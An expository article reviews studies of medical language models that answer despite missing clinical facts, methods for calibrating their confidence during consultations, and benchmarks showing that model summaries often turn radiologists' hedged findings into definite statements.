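Most of the methods described so far rely on software to withhold doubtful answers, but a model can also decline in its own reply. Llama 2 hedged more on absurd questions, such as the one about Einstein's iPhone, but a clinical question can look ordinary even when it lacks a decisive fact. Recent tests suggest that models seldom decline such incomplete questions, and that those that do often decline complete ones too.

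### Removing the decisive fact

In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, MedAbstain, from 1,007 MedQA questions and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical questions. GPT-4.1 mini listed the key facts in each question, chose the one whose removal would make the known answer hardest to reach, and rewrote the question without it, leaving the answer options unchanged. The researchers tested models on both versions of every question, with and without an extra option to abstain, which was placed at random among the others.

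The researchers tested about twenty open models from the Llama, Phi, Qwen and Gemma families and four OpenAI models. All of these models are well behind the current generation. The table gives MedQA results for some of them, with no worked examples in the prompt. The accuracy figures come from the versions without an abstain option.

| Model | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy, fact removed | Declined, intact | Declined, fact removed |
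|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82% | 69% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Phi-4 | 69% | 54% | 1% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 56% | 3% | 4% |
| MedGemma 4B | 53% | 45% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60% | 47% | 8% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61% | 48% | 13% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 43% | 38% | 49% |

Most models almost never declined to answer. Qwen2.5-7B declined often, but it did so nearly as often when the question was complete, so its refusals are weak evidence that a fact is missing.

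The prompt probably discouraged abstention, because it told the models that only one option was correct and asked them to make their best effort to select it. But the prompt can't be the whole explanation. *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) presented abstaining as a safety-critical decision with clinical consequences, and the models tested still rarely abstained, even when the question itself was hidden.

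The OpenAI models may well decline very rarely, but the zeros reported for them could partly reflect how the software read or recorded their answers. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4.1 nano got only 23% of the intact questions right with the abstain option present, which is close to guessing. A model choosing almost at random should pick a randomly placed abstain option fairly often, yet its recorded abstention rate was also exactly zero. Under the same prompt, GPT-4.1's published results for intact and altered questions are identical to four decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

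### Should the models have declined?

Removing a fact doesn't always make a question unanswerable. Human annotators reviewed 49 of the altered questions and judged that a clinician would decline, ask for more information or order tests in 38 of them (78%). The Qwen models refused seven times in this sample, and five of those refusals were appropriate, so the models declined 13% of the 38 questions they should have declined. The share of refusals that were appropriate (71%) is very uncertain because it rests on seven cases.

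GPT-4.1 still chose the official answer to 69% of the altered questions. If the annotators' 78% holds for the whole set, then on at least 47% of the questions GPT-4.1 was marked right although a clinician would have declined to answer. Answer options make guessing easier, and MedQA is public, so the model may have seen the original questions in training. Memorization can't fully explain the result, because the model also scored fairly well on the private AMBOSS questions, with 76% accuracy on intact questions and 60% on altered ones. But each exam question has only one patient, whose diagnosis is fixed. In a clinic, two patients with the same incomplete history can have different diseases, so the exam's answer would be wrong for one of them.

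Showing the models four worked examples seemed to help in some cases. With the examples, Qwen3-8B declined 29% of altered questions, up from 13%, and 6% of intact ones, down from 8%. However, abstaining was the correct answer in about a quarter of the examples shown with altered questions and in none of those shown with intact ones, so the model may simply have copied the rate of abstention in its examples.

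Machcha and colleagues also conclude that offering an abstain option raises a model's uncertainty far more than removing a fact does. They measured uncertainty by the size of conformal prediction sets, but an extra option can enlarge a set by itself. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o mini's sets grew from five options to six because they contained every option both times. The comparison is more informative for Llama 3.1 8B, whose sets averaged 2.3 options at first, 2.7 with the abstain option added, 2.7 with the fact removed and 3.5 with both changes.

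### Removing the right answer

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, August 2026) took 500 MedMCQA questions and replaced the correct option in each with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", leaving every clinical detail in place. Only that option counted as correct, so a model's accuracy was the rate at which it declined to answer, which is different from what the paper's title suggests it tests.

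The table shows how the models' accuracy and stated confidence changed. A confident error is a wrong answer with a stated confidence above 0.8.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Confidence before | Confidence after | Confident errors before | Confident errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 19% | 0.81 | 0.69 | 3% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 38% | 0.91 | 0.86 | 18% | 43% |
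| GPT-4o mini | 71% | 37% | 0.90 | 0.87 | 25% | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75% | 16% | 0.91 | 0.97 | 22% | 83% |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 24% | 0.99 | 1.00 | 50% | 76% |

For four of the five models, accuracy fell sharply but confidence barely changed. GPT-5 was the exception. It declined less often than GPT-4o, but its confidence fell by 0.12, and about three-quarters of its wrong answers had a confidence of 0.8 or lower. Software that withheld answers at or below that level would have caught most of GPT-5's errors, but it would probably also have withheld many good answers to the original questions, where the model's average confidence was only 0.81.

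The wording of the new option may have made the models look worse than they are. The questions still contain enough information, but the right answer is missing from the list, so "none of the above" would be more accurate. A model able to work out the right answer may therefore reject "insufficient information" as false. Choosing a wrong treatment instead is still a bad outcome, but it is weak evidence of how the model would respond to a patient who doesn't mention an ulcer.

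In a separate test, Tahermazandarani and colleagues kept the correct option and added warnings that details might be missing. Even the strongest warning changed accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points and average confidence by at most about 0.04. They interpret this as a failure to respond to uncertainty, but nothing was missing from these questions, so ignoring the warning was reasonable.

### Asking instead of declining

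A model can only answer or decline an exam question. In a consultation, it can also reply with a clarifying question, which is probably the right response to the question about taking ibuprofen.

Liu and colleagues had a language model rewrite clear exam questions vaguely, then trained a probe to distinguish the vague questions from the clear ones using the answering model's activations at the end of each question. Their system asks for clarification when the probe's score is above a threshold, which raised accuracy by an average of about 9.5% across four open models. Because a language model wrote every vague question in the training data, the probe may partly have learned to recognise the style of the rewriting, and real patients may be vague in other ways.

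A consultation usually takes more than one exchange, so a useful confidence score has to change as the evidence comes in. In *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (January 2026), Ren, Zhan and colleagues tested this with 583 cases drawn from synthetic patients, doctor–patient dialogues, and MedQA questions without their answer options. They revealed each case in six steps, from a single sentence or exchange up to the whole record. At each step, Llama 3.1 or GPT-4.1 named a diagnosis, and the researchers scored the confidence of that diagnosis. They compared 27 scoring methods on Llama, and the 11 that don't need token probabilities on GPT-4.1.

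Accuracy rose roughly linearly as the models saw more of the case. Whether confidence rose with it depended heavily on the method and the data. For Llama, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.77 on the MedQA cases and 0.50 on the synthetic patients. Stated confidence was steadier, and its average at each step correlated with accuracy at 0.87 or higher for both models on all three sources.

That correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it compares six averages. A score that rose with the length of the transcript would also correlate strongly, without distinguishing one patient from another. On the synthetic patients and the dialogues, stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.63 to 0.68.

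Two of the paper's examples show older problems recurring when information is missing. In one, Llama wrongly diagnosed "anticholinergic toxicity", which its tokenizer splits into five pieces. Llama was very unsure of the first piece but nearly certain of the rest, so the average probability was 0.75. The acetaminophen example illustrated the same dilution with invented numbers. In the other example, a patient mentions only a fever, and the model answers "flu" almost every time because flu is common. Its repeated answers agree, although a cold or pneumonia would fit just as well.

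Ren and colleagues propose MedConf, which checks the evidence directly. The model names a diagnosis, retrieves medical texts about it and lists the expected symptoms with their importance. It then marks each symptom as supported, missing or contradicted by what the patient has said, and states a confidence from 0 to 100. For a patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, a diagnosis of appendicitis gets a confidence of 30, because several decisive symptoms haven't come up yet. MedConf had the highest AUROC in all six combinations of model and data, between 0.67 and 0.80.

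The researchers also used four of the methods to run simulated consultations. The software kept asking the virtual patient questions until the confidence passed a threshold, then gave a diagnosis.

| Confidence method | Average utterances per consultation | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 5.2 | 24% |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 18.0 | 30% |
| Stated confidence | 25.0 | 36% |
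| MedConf | 17.8 | 36% |

Token probability was high from the start, so consultations that relied on it ended too early. MedConf matched the accuracy of stated confidence in fewer exchanges, but this comparison depends on the thresholds, since a lower threshold for stated confidence would also have shortened its consultations, perhaps with little loss of accuracy. Results over a range of thresholds would show which method is better. A system that is wrong in 64% of cases should not diagnose patients, even if it times its questions well.

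### When is the evidence sufficient?

In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) define the sufficiency of evidence by how often a model answers correctly when given it. They sample ten answers from the model for each set of evidence and count how many are right. If eight are right, the model's confidence before answering should be 0.8. If another test result raises the success rate to 1, the confidence should rise by 0.2.

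SuffiCE has the model choose between two letters, A to answer now and S to seek more information. It applies softmax to the model's scores for these letters and uses the probability of A as the confidence. Training adjusts the model so that this confidence matches measured success rates. The clinical training cases come from MedQA and from real emergency admissions for four abdominal diseases. The researchers split each case into history, examination, imaging and other tests, and showed the model different combinations of these parts.

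In one MedQA case, a two-day-old boy has green vomit and a swollen abdomen, and has not passed his first stool. The diagnosis is Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. An X-ray shows a blockage, which could have several causes, and a biopsy confirms the disease. The table gives results for Qwen3.5-9B.

| Evidence shown | Success rate | Confidence before training | Confidence after training |
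|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| History and examination | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| History and X-ray | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Before training, the model was nearly certain throughout. After training, a confidence threshold of 0.8 would have made it wait for the biopsy, although its confidence of 0.50 from the history alone is still far too high.

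Calibration alone isn't enough for a consultation. A model that assigned every row the average success rate, 0.60, would be perfectly calibrated on this case, but its scores would give no basis for deciding when to stop asking questions.

SuffiCE improved AUROC for all four models tested, by 0.01 to 0.16 on the clinical cases. The correlation between changes in confidence and changes in success rose from 0.25–0.45 to 0.39–0.63, so confidence still follows the evidence only loosely. The training needs cases with known answers, and the researchers prepared the combinations of evidence in advance, so they haven't tested the method in a live conversation. SuffiCE also doesn't indicate which test to order.

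Ren and colleagues would disagree with this definition of sufficiency, because they want confidence to reflect whether the information is complete as well as whether the answer is right. The difference matters when a model guesses well. If Qwen had named Hirschsprung disease ten times out of ten from the history alone, SuffiCE would have trained it to answer at once, even though a surgeon would still want the biopsy. Success rates are good predictors of whether an answer will be right on similar cases, but a decision to operate also needs evidence that rules out the alternatives for this particular child.

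### The costs of refusing and of guessing

Whether a refusal is worth the right answers it withholds depends on how harmful a false answer is. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, a refusal is worth 0 and a wrong answer costs $h$ points. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, giving it is better than declining when

$$p - (1 - p)h > 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{h}{1 + h}$$

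If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right.

With step-by-step reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B declined 60% of the intact MedQA questions, and its accuracy fell from 53% to 27%. The table compares it with a hypothetical stronger model, per 100 intact questions.

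| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, must answer | 53 | 47 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, may decline | 27 | 13 | 60 |
| Stronger model, must answer | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Stronger model, may decline | 65 | 5 | 30 |

By declining, Qwen lost 26 right answers and avoided 34 wrong ones, which was worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least three-quarters as much harm as a right one does good. That is surely true for a drug dose. Accuracy treats a refusal and a wrong answer as equally bad, which is the only reason the fall in accuracy looks disastrous. The stronger model declined half as often but lost 25 right answers to avoid 5 wrong ones. Its refusals make sense only if a wrong answer does more than five times as much harm as a right one does good.

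A system that asks a follow-up question instead of declining can still give many of the right answers it would otherwise have withheld, provided the patient replies. The main drawback is the extra time. Asking doesn't help when the patient has already given all the relevant information and the model lacks the knowledge to answer.

### How often current models guess

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the firm Artificial Analysis, measures lack of knowledge by testing factual recall across many subjects. It is not a medical test, and it doesn't remove details from patients' cases. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the proportion of wrong answers, as opposed to refusals, among the questions a model fails to answer correctly.

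In autumn 2026 this rate varied widely among leading models. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), it reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. A model that knew the answers to 60 out of 100 questions would give about 24 false answers at a rate of 59% and about 2 at a rate of 4%.

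So capable models don't have to guess frequently. But a low guessing rate doesn't prove good judgment. On an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 led the test, but the lowest guessing rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that must therefore be declining nearly every question it can't answer.

Over-refusal can improve the figure. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, guesses wrongly on 20 and declines 20. Its rate is 50%, because it gave false answers to 20 of the 40 questions it didn't answer correctly. If it also declines 20 questions it could have answered correctly, the rate drops to 33%, because the same 20 false answers are now divided by 60.

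## Hedge words that carry a diagnosis

When a model writes "possibly" in a trivia answer, the word usually expresses doubt about the answer. In a radiology report, "possible pneumonia" is a finding. The radiologist has judged that pneumonia is one reasonable explanation for the scan. A model that summarises the report has to keep the word to be accurate, so counting hedge words can make a faithful summary seem uncertain.

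Suppose a CT report describes a shadow in the right lung that is possibly pneumonia and a spot on the liver that is likely a cyst. The images are blurred, so the radiologist adds that a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) cannot be excluded. Here are two invented summaries of the report.

| Summary | Hedges | Statements that match the report |
|---|---|---|
| "Possible pneumonia in the right lung. Liver lesion likely a cyst. Pulmonary embolism cannot be excluded." | 3 | 3 of 3 |
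| "Pneumonia in the right lung. The liver lesion is a cyst. No pulmonary embolism." | 0 | 0 of 3 |

A filter based on hedge words would withhold the first summary and release the second, which might lead a doctor to stop looking for a clot. Semantic entropy wouldn't necessarily help, because a model could produce the same summary on every run, whether it was the first or the second.

### What a radiologist's hedge tells the next doctor

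*Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis* (Siriphiphatcharoen, Kaewlai and colleagues, 2026) compared the wording of 983 CT reports with the patients' final diagnoses. Of the patients whose reports had negative wording, such as "normal appendix", 0.8% had appendicitis, compared with 95.2% of those whose reports had positive wording. Another 152 reports used phrases such as "possible" or "cannot be excluded", and 35.5% of those patients had appendicitis. If software changed all 152 reports to "appendicitis", it would be wrong about 98 patients, or about 54 if it changed them to "normal appendix".

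The positive group included reports with the phrases "likely" or "consistent with appendicitis". The study doesn't report accuracy separately for these phrases, but they evidently don't always signal much doubt.

Two radiologists then reread the 152 hedged reports without looking at the scans and judged 33 to be negative. Only one of those 33 patients had appendicitis. The rest of a report can therefore show that "cannot be excluded" means very little. In *The rules of actionable reporting*, McCoubrie (2026) distinguishes honest uncertainty from hedging to avoid commitment, which he considers a disservice to patients. The text alone often doesn't show which kind a hedge is, so the safest summary a model can write keeps the hedge.

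Such wording affects what doctors do next. *Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports After Educational Interventions* cites a study by Rosenkrantz in which the likelihood of follow-up imaging was 75% after "most likely a cyst, although tumor not excluded" and 2% after "benign cyst".

Under American billing rules, hospitals code an inpatient's "possible" or "probable" discharge diagnosis as if it were established, according to RACmonitor's *Don't be Uncertain about Uncertain Diagnoses*. The rule doesn't apply to outpatients. Researchers who use inpatient billing codes as an answer key could therefore count "possible pneumonia" as pneumonia.

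### The "Possible or Definite?" benchmark

Du, Lu and Qu (2026) tested whether models preserve a clinician's uncertainty when they rewrite a document in *Possible or Definite?*. They collected 1,200 documents, 200 of each of six types: three sections of discharge summaries (assessment, brief hospital course and discharge diagnosis), two sections of radiology reports (findings and impression), and full pathology reports.

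A doctor can rule out one disease and suspect another in the same report, so a single label for the whole report can't capture both judgments. Du and colleagues instead labelled pairs of a medical statement (the target) and the phrase that sets its certainty (the cue). In "pulmonary embolism cannot be excluded", the target is "pulmonary embolism" and the cue is "cannot be excluded". The benchmark has 9,184 pairs at five levels of certainty.

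| Level | Example cues | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly absent | "no evidence of", "denies" | 3,233 |
| Probably present | "likely", "consistent with" | 2,147 |
| Possibly present | "possible", "cannot exclude" | 2,631 |
| Indeterminate | "unclear", "too small to characterize" | 467 |
| Mentioned only as something to check | "rule out", "evaluate for" | 706 |

The researchers used fixed rules to find the pairs, because labels from a language model might have shared the weaknesses of the models under test. The software searched each sentence for a cue, took the neighbouring phrase as the target and tried to match it to a medical concept in the UMLS. Two of the researchers, who have medical backgrounds, checked 891 pairs and judged 82% correct on average, with a kappa of 0.61 for their agreement.

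Three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b) rewrote every document in two ways, as a short handoff summary for the next clinician and as a plain-language version for the patient. They did each task with an ordinary prompt and with a guarded one, which told them not to add facts or turn hedged statements into definite ones. For the targets that appeared in the output, the table shows how often the model kept the original level and how often it removed the cue and stated the target as definite.

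| Model and task | Level kept: ordinary prompt | Level kept: guarded prompt | Made definite: ordinary prompt | Made definite: guarded prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, patient version | 34% | 43% | 45% | 40% |
| Claude, handoff summary | 43% | 63% | 42% | 25% |
| Gemini, patient version | 39% | 46% | 43% | 37% |
| Gemini, handoff summary | 46% | 63% | 38% | 24% |
| gpt-oss, patient version | 38% | 48% | 43% | 34% |
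| gpt-oss, handoff summary | 44% | 56% | 38% | 29% |

With the ordinary prompt, every model kept the original level of certainty less than half the time. Most errors increased certainty. Models made about two in five targets definite, made another 4% to 6% more certain but not definite, and added doubt to only 1% or 2%. The guarded prompt helped in every case, especially with handoff summaries, but the models still left out many hedges.

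The models also dropped many targets. With the ordinary prompt, Claude's patient versions mentioned only 33% of them, so about 11% of the original statements appeared there with the same certainty. Some of this loss is harmless, because a summary has to leave things out and "lung infection" can be a good translation of "pneumonia" even if the software doesn't match the two.

The problem didn't show up in BERTScore, a standard measure of text similarity. Scores stayed between 82% and 87% for all the combinations in the table, while the share of levels kept ranged from 34% to 63%.

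Gemini was better at recognising uncertainty than at preserving it. It correctly labelled 78% of 500 pairs when given definitions of the levels, doing best on absent conditions and worst on possible ones. It correctly ordered two statements by certainty 86% of the time, but ordered only 48% of sets of five perfectly. Du and colleagues suggest that models can recognise a hedge but give it low priority when writing short, fluent text. This seems plausible, and errors in the benchmark's labels may account for some of Gemini's apparent mistakes.

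### How large is the shift towards certainty?

The sizes of these effects are less certain than their direction. Du and colleagues don't explain how the software determined the level of certainty in the rewritten text. If it searched for the original cues, it would have missed some ordinary ways of expressing doubt. The list includes "may be" and "may represent" but not "may have", so "You may have pneumonia" could count as a definite diagnosis. "You do not have pneumonia" also contains none of the listed cues, and about a third of the pairs are negations. Such sentences are most likely in patient versions, which might partly explain why those scored worse. The published rates also don't account for 7% to 16% of the retained targets.

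A separate test found the same tendency without relying on a list of cues. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models paraphrase or simplify 800 chest X-ray report sentences, half of which expressed uncertainty. GPT-5.4 mini judged whether each original or its rewrite sounded more certain, without being told which was which. On other texts from the study, its judgments matched the average human rating better than a typical individual rater's did.

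The models changed the certainty of 12.5% to 38% of the sentences, depending on the model and task. Four of the five raised it 1.5 to 3 times as often as they lowered it. The fifth, Llama 3.3 70B, lowered it more often than it raised it.

Both studies tested Claude Haiku 4.5. Belem and colleagues found a change of any kind in 20% of its simplified sentences, while Du and colleagues found that it made 45% of the targets in its patient versions definite. The tests differ, since half of the X-ray sentences contained no hedge and single sentences are easier to rewrite than whole documents. But the gap is large enough to suggest that missed cues inflated the higher figure.

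Small changes can also accumulate. When Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly paraphrased its own output, the share of X-ray sentences that sounded more certain than the original rose from 20% after one round to 40% after five. This would be a concern in a hospital where each summary is based on the previous one.

A larger model doesn't reliably prevent changes in certainty. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 27% of the paraphrased X-ray sentences, compared with 29% for Haiku. In tests on scientific findings, a prompt that included an instruction to preserve certainty made increases and decreases about equally common, but the models still changed the certainty of about 40% of the texts.

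In *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026) altered terms in radiology reports, for example replacing "no evidence" with "cannot exclude", and checked whether the patient summaries changed accordingly. GPT-5 mini's summaries failed to reflect 22% of the altered certainty terms, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's failed to reflect 20%.

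Models sometimes add hedges too. In a sample of GPT-5 mini's summaries, Paschali and colleagues classified 100 additions that the reports didn't support, and 12 were qualifiers about confidence. A hedge count would include these but couldn't distinguish them from the radiologist's own.

### How readers interpret hedges

It is hard to judge whether a summary preserves certainty when readers disagree about what the words mean. Two radiologists judged this for 105 of the summaries in Paschali and colleagues' study, and their agreement had a macro F1 of 0.50. The paper calls this moderate agreement, but two people answering at random, with the same proportion of yeses, would also score about 0.50.

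da Silva, Mendes and colleagues (2022), in *Communication in radiology*, asked 56 radiologists and 50 referring doctors at a Brazilian cancer centre to rank ten terms from 1 (most against a diagnosis) to 10 (most in favour). The group averages were often close, with "compatible" at 9.2 for both. But radiologists ranked "suspicious" well above "possible", at 8.2 and 6.9, while referring doctors put "possible" slightly higher, at 7.8 and 7.4. Individuals disagreed much more than the averages suggest. Rankings of "consistent" ran from 3 to 10 among radiologists.

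Radiologists' use of these words doesn't match how often the conditions are present, either. Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, compared 2,662 chest X-ray reports with reports of matching CT scans, which show more detail. They used a survey of radiologists to interpret each phrase. Conditions described with phrases such as "possibly" tended to be present more often than the phrase implied, while those described as "likely" tended to be present less often.

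Patients' interpretations also vary. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of 33 studies of the general public, found that average estimates for "rare" ranged from 7% to 21%, and those for "common" from 34% to 71%. Both words describe how often something happens, so these estimates are only indirect evidence of how patients interpret "possible pneumonia". In 10 of the 12 groups asked, most participants preferred numbers, alone or with words. But a model that translated "possible" as "40%" would add precision that the radiologist never gave.

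### Whose doubt is it?

Suppose a radiologist writes "possible pneumonia" on Monday, and a clear CT scan on Tuesday makes pneumonia very unlikely. An accurate summary of Monday's report still says "possible pneumonia", and the model's confidence in that summary may be close to 100%. A hedge count can't separate the radiologist's doubt, the patient's current probability of pneumonia, and the model's confidence in its summary. Stated confidence can be ambiguous too, because "90%" might refer to the summary or to the disease.

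To check the radiologist's doubt, a measure has to match each statement in the summary to one in the source and compare their certainty. Belem and colleagues define the shift as

$$\delta = c(\text{rewrite}) - c(\text{source})$$

where $c$ is the expressed certainty on a scale from 0 to 1. For the invented CT report, suppose "possible" means a 0.4 chance of disease, "likely" 0.8 and "cannot be excluded" 0.2. The faithful summary has a shift of 0 for all three statements. The false one has shifts of +0.6, +0.2 and −0.2, an average change of 0.33 when the signs are ignored. Hedge words don't count against a summary here unless they differ in strength from those in the source.

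The direction of a change in certainty matters because a writer can become more certain that a disease is present or that it is absent. Du and colleagues' scale orders statements by how firmly the writer commits to them, so changing "possible pneumonia" to either "no pneumonia" or "likely pneumonia" would count as a move towards certainty. The first change might stop a patient's treatment, while the second might start it.

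Fixed values such as 0.4 are too simple for real reports. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) had two radiologists place "less likely" and "most likely", each in ten sentences, on a scale from 0 to 100, and told them the answer might depend on context. Wang, Lam and colleagues represent each phrase as a distribution over probabilities. "Maybe", for example, could be centred on 0.5 and taper on both sides. A measure based on distributions could ignore changes too small for most readers to notice.

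Repeated summaries can help reveal the model's uncertainty if some contain "possible pneumonia" and others contain only "pneumonia". If they all omit the hedge, only a comparison with the source will reveal the error. Such consistent omission may be common, since Belem and colleagues found that greedy decoding changed certainty more often than sampling did, mainly by increasing it.

Doubt about the patient matters most when a model recommends what to do. A formula used in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* offers one way to separate it from the model's own doubt:

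$$\text{entropy of the answers} = \text{reduction from clarifying the input} + \text{entropy that remains}$$

Suppose a report reads "possible pneumonia" and the model recommends antibiotics in half of its answers, which gives an entropy of 0.69 nats. If it always recommends them when the prompt confirms pneumonia and never when the prompt rules it out, the remaining entropy is zero, and all the uncertainty was about whether the patient has pneumonia. If its answers are still evenly split in both cases, the full 0.69 nats remain, and the uncertainty is about the treatment.

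The paper tested this approach on ambiguous wording, not on hedged diagnoses. On one set of statements, the approach distinguished ambiguous from unambiguous ones with an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.58 for semantic entropy. In a simulated consultation, a patient described phlegm as "pretty dark", which could mean pus or blood. The approach flagged the phrase, and the doctor next asked about blood.

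Applying it to "possible pneumonia" would also require a realistic probability for each clarification. If the software gave "has pneumonia" and "doesn't have pneumonia" equal weight, it would treat a patient with a 10% risk as if the risk were 50%. The probabilities would have to come from outcomes like those in the appendicitis study, where hedged reports corresponded to a risk of about one in three.
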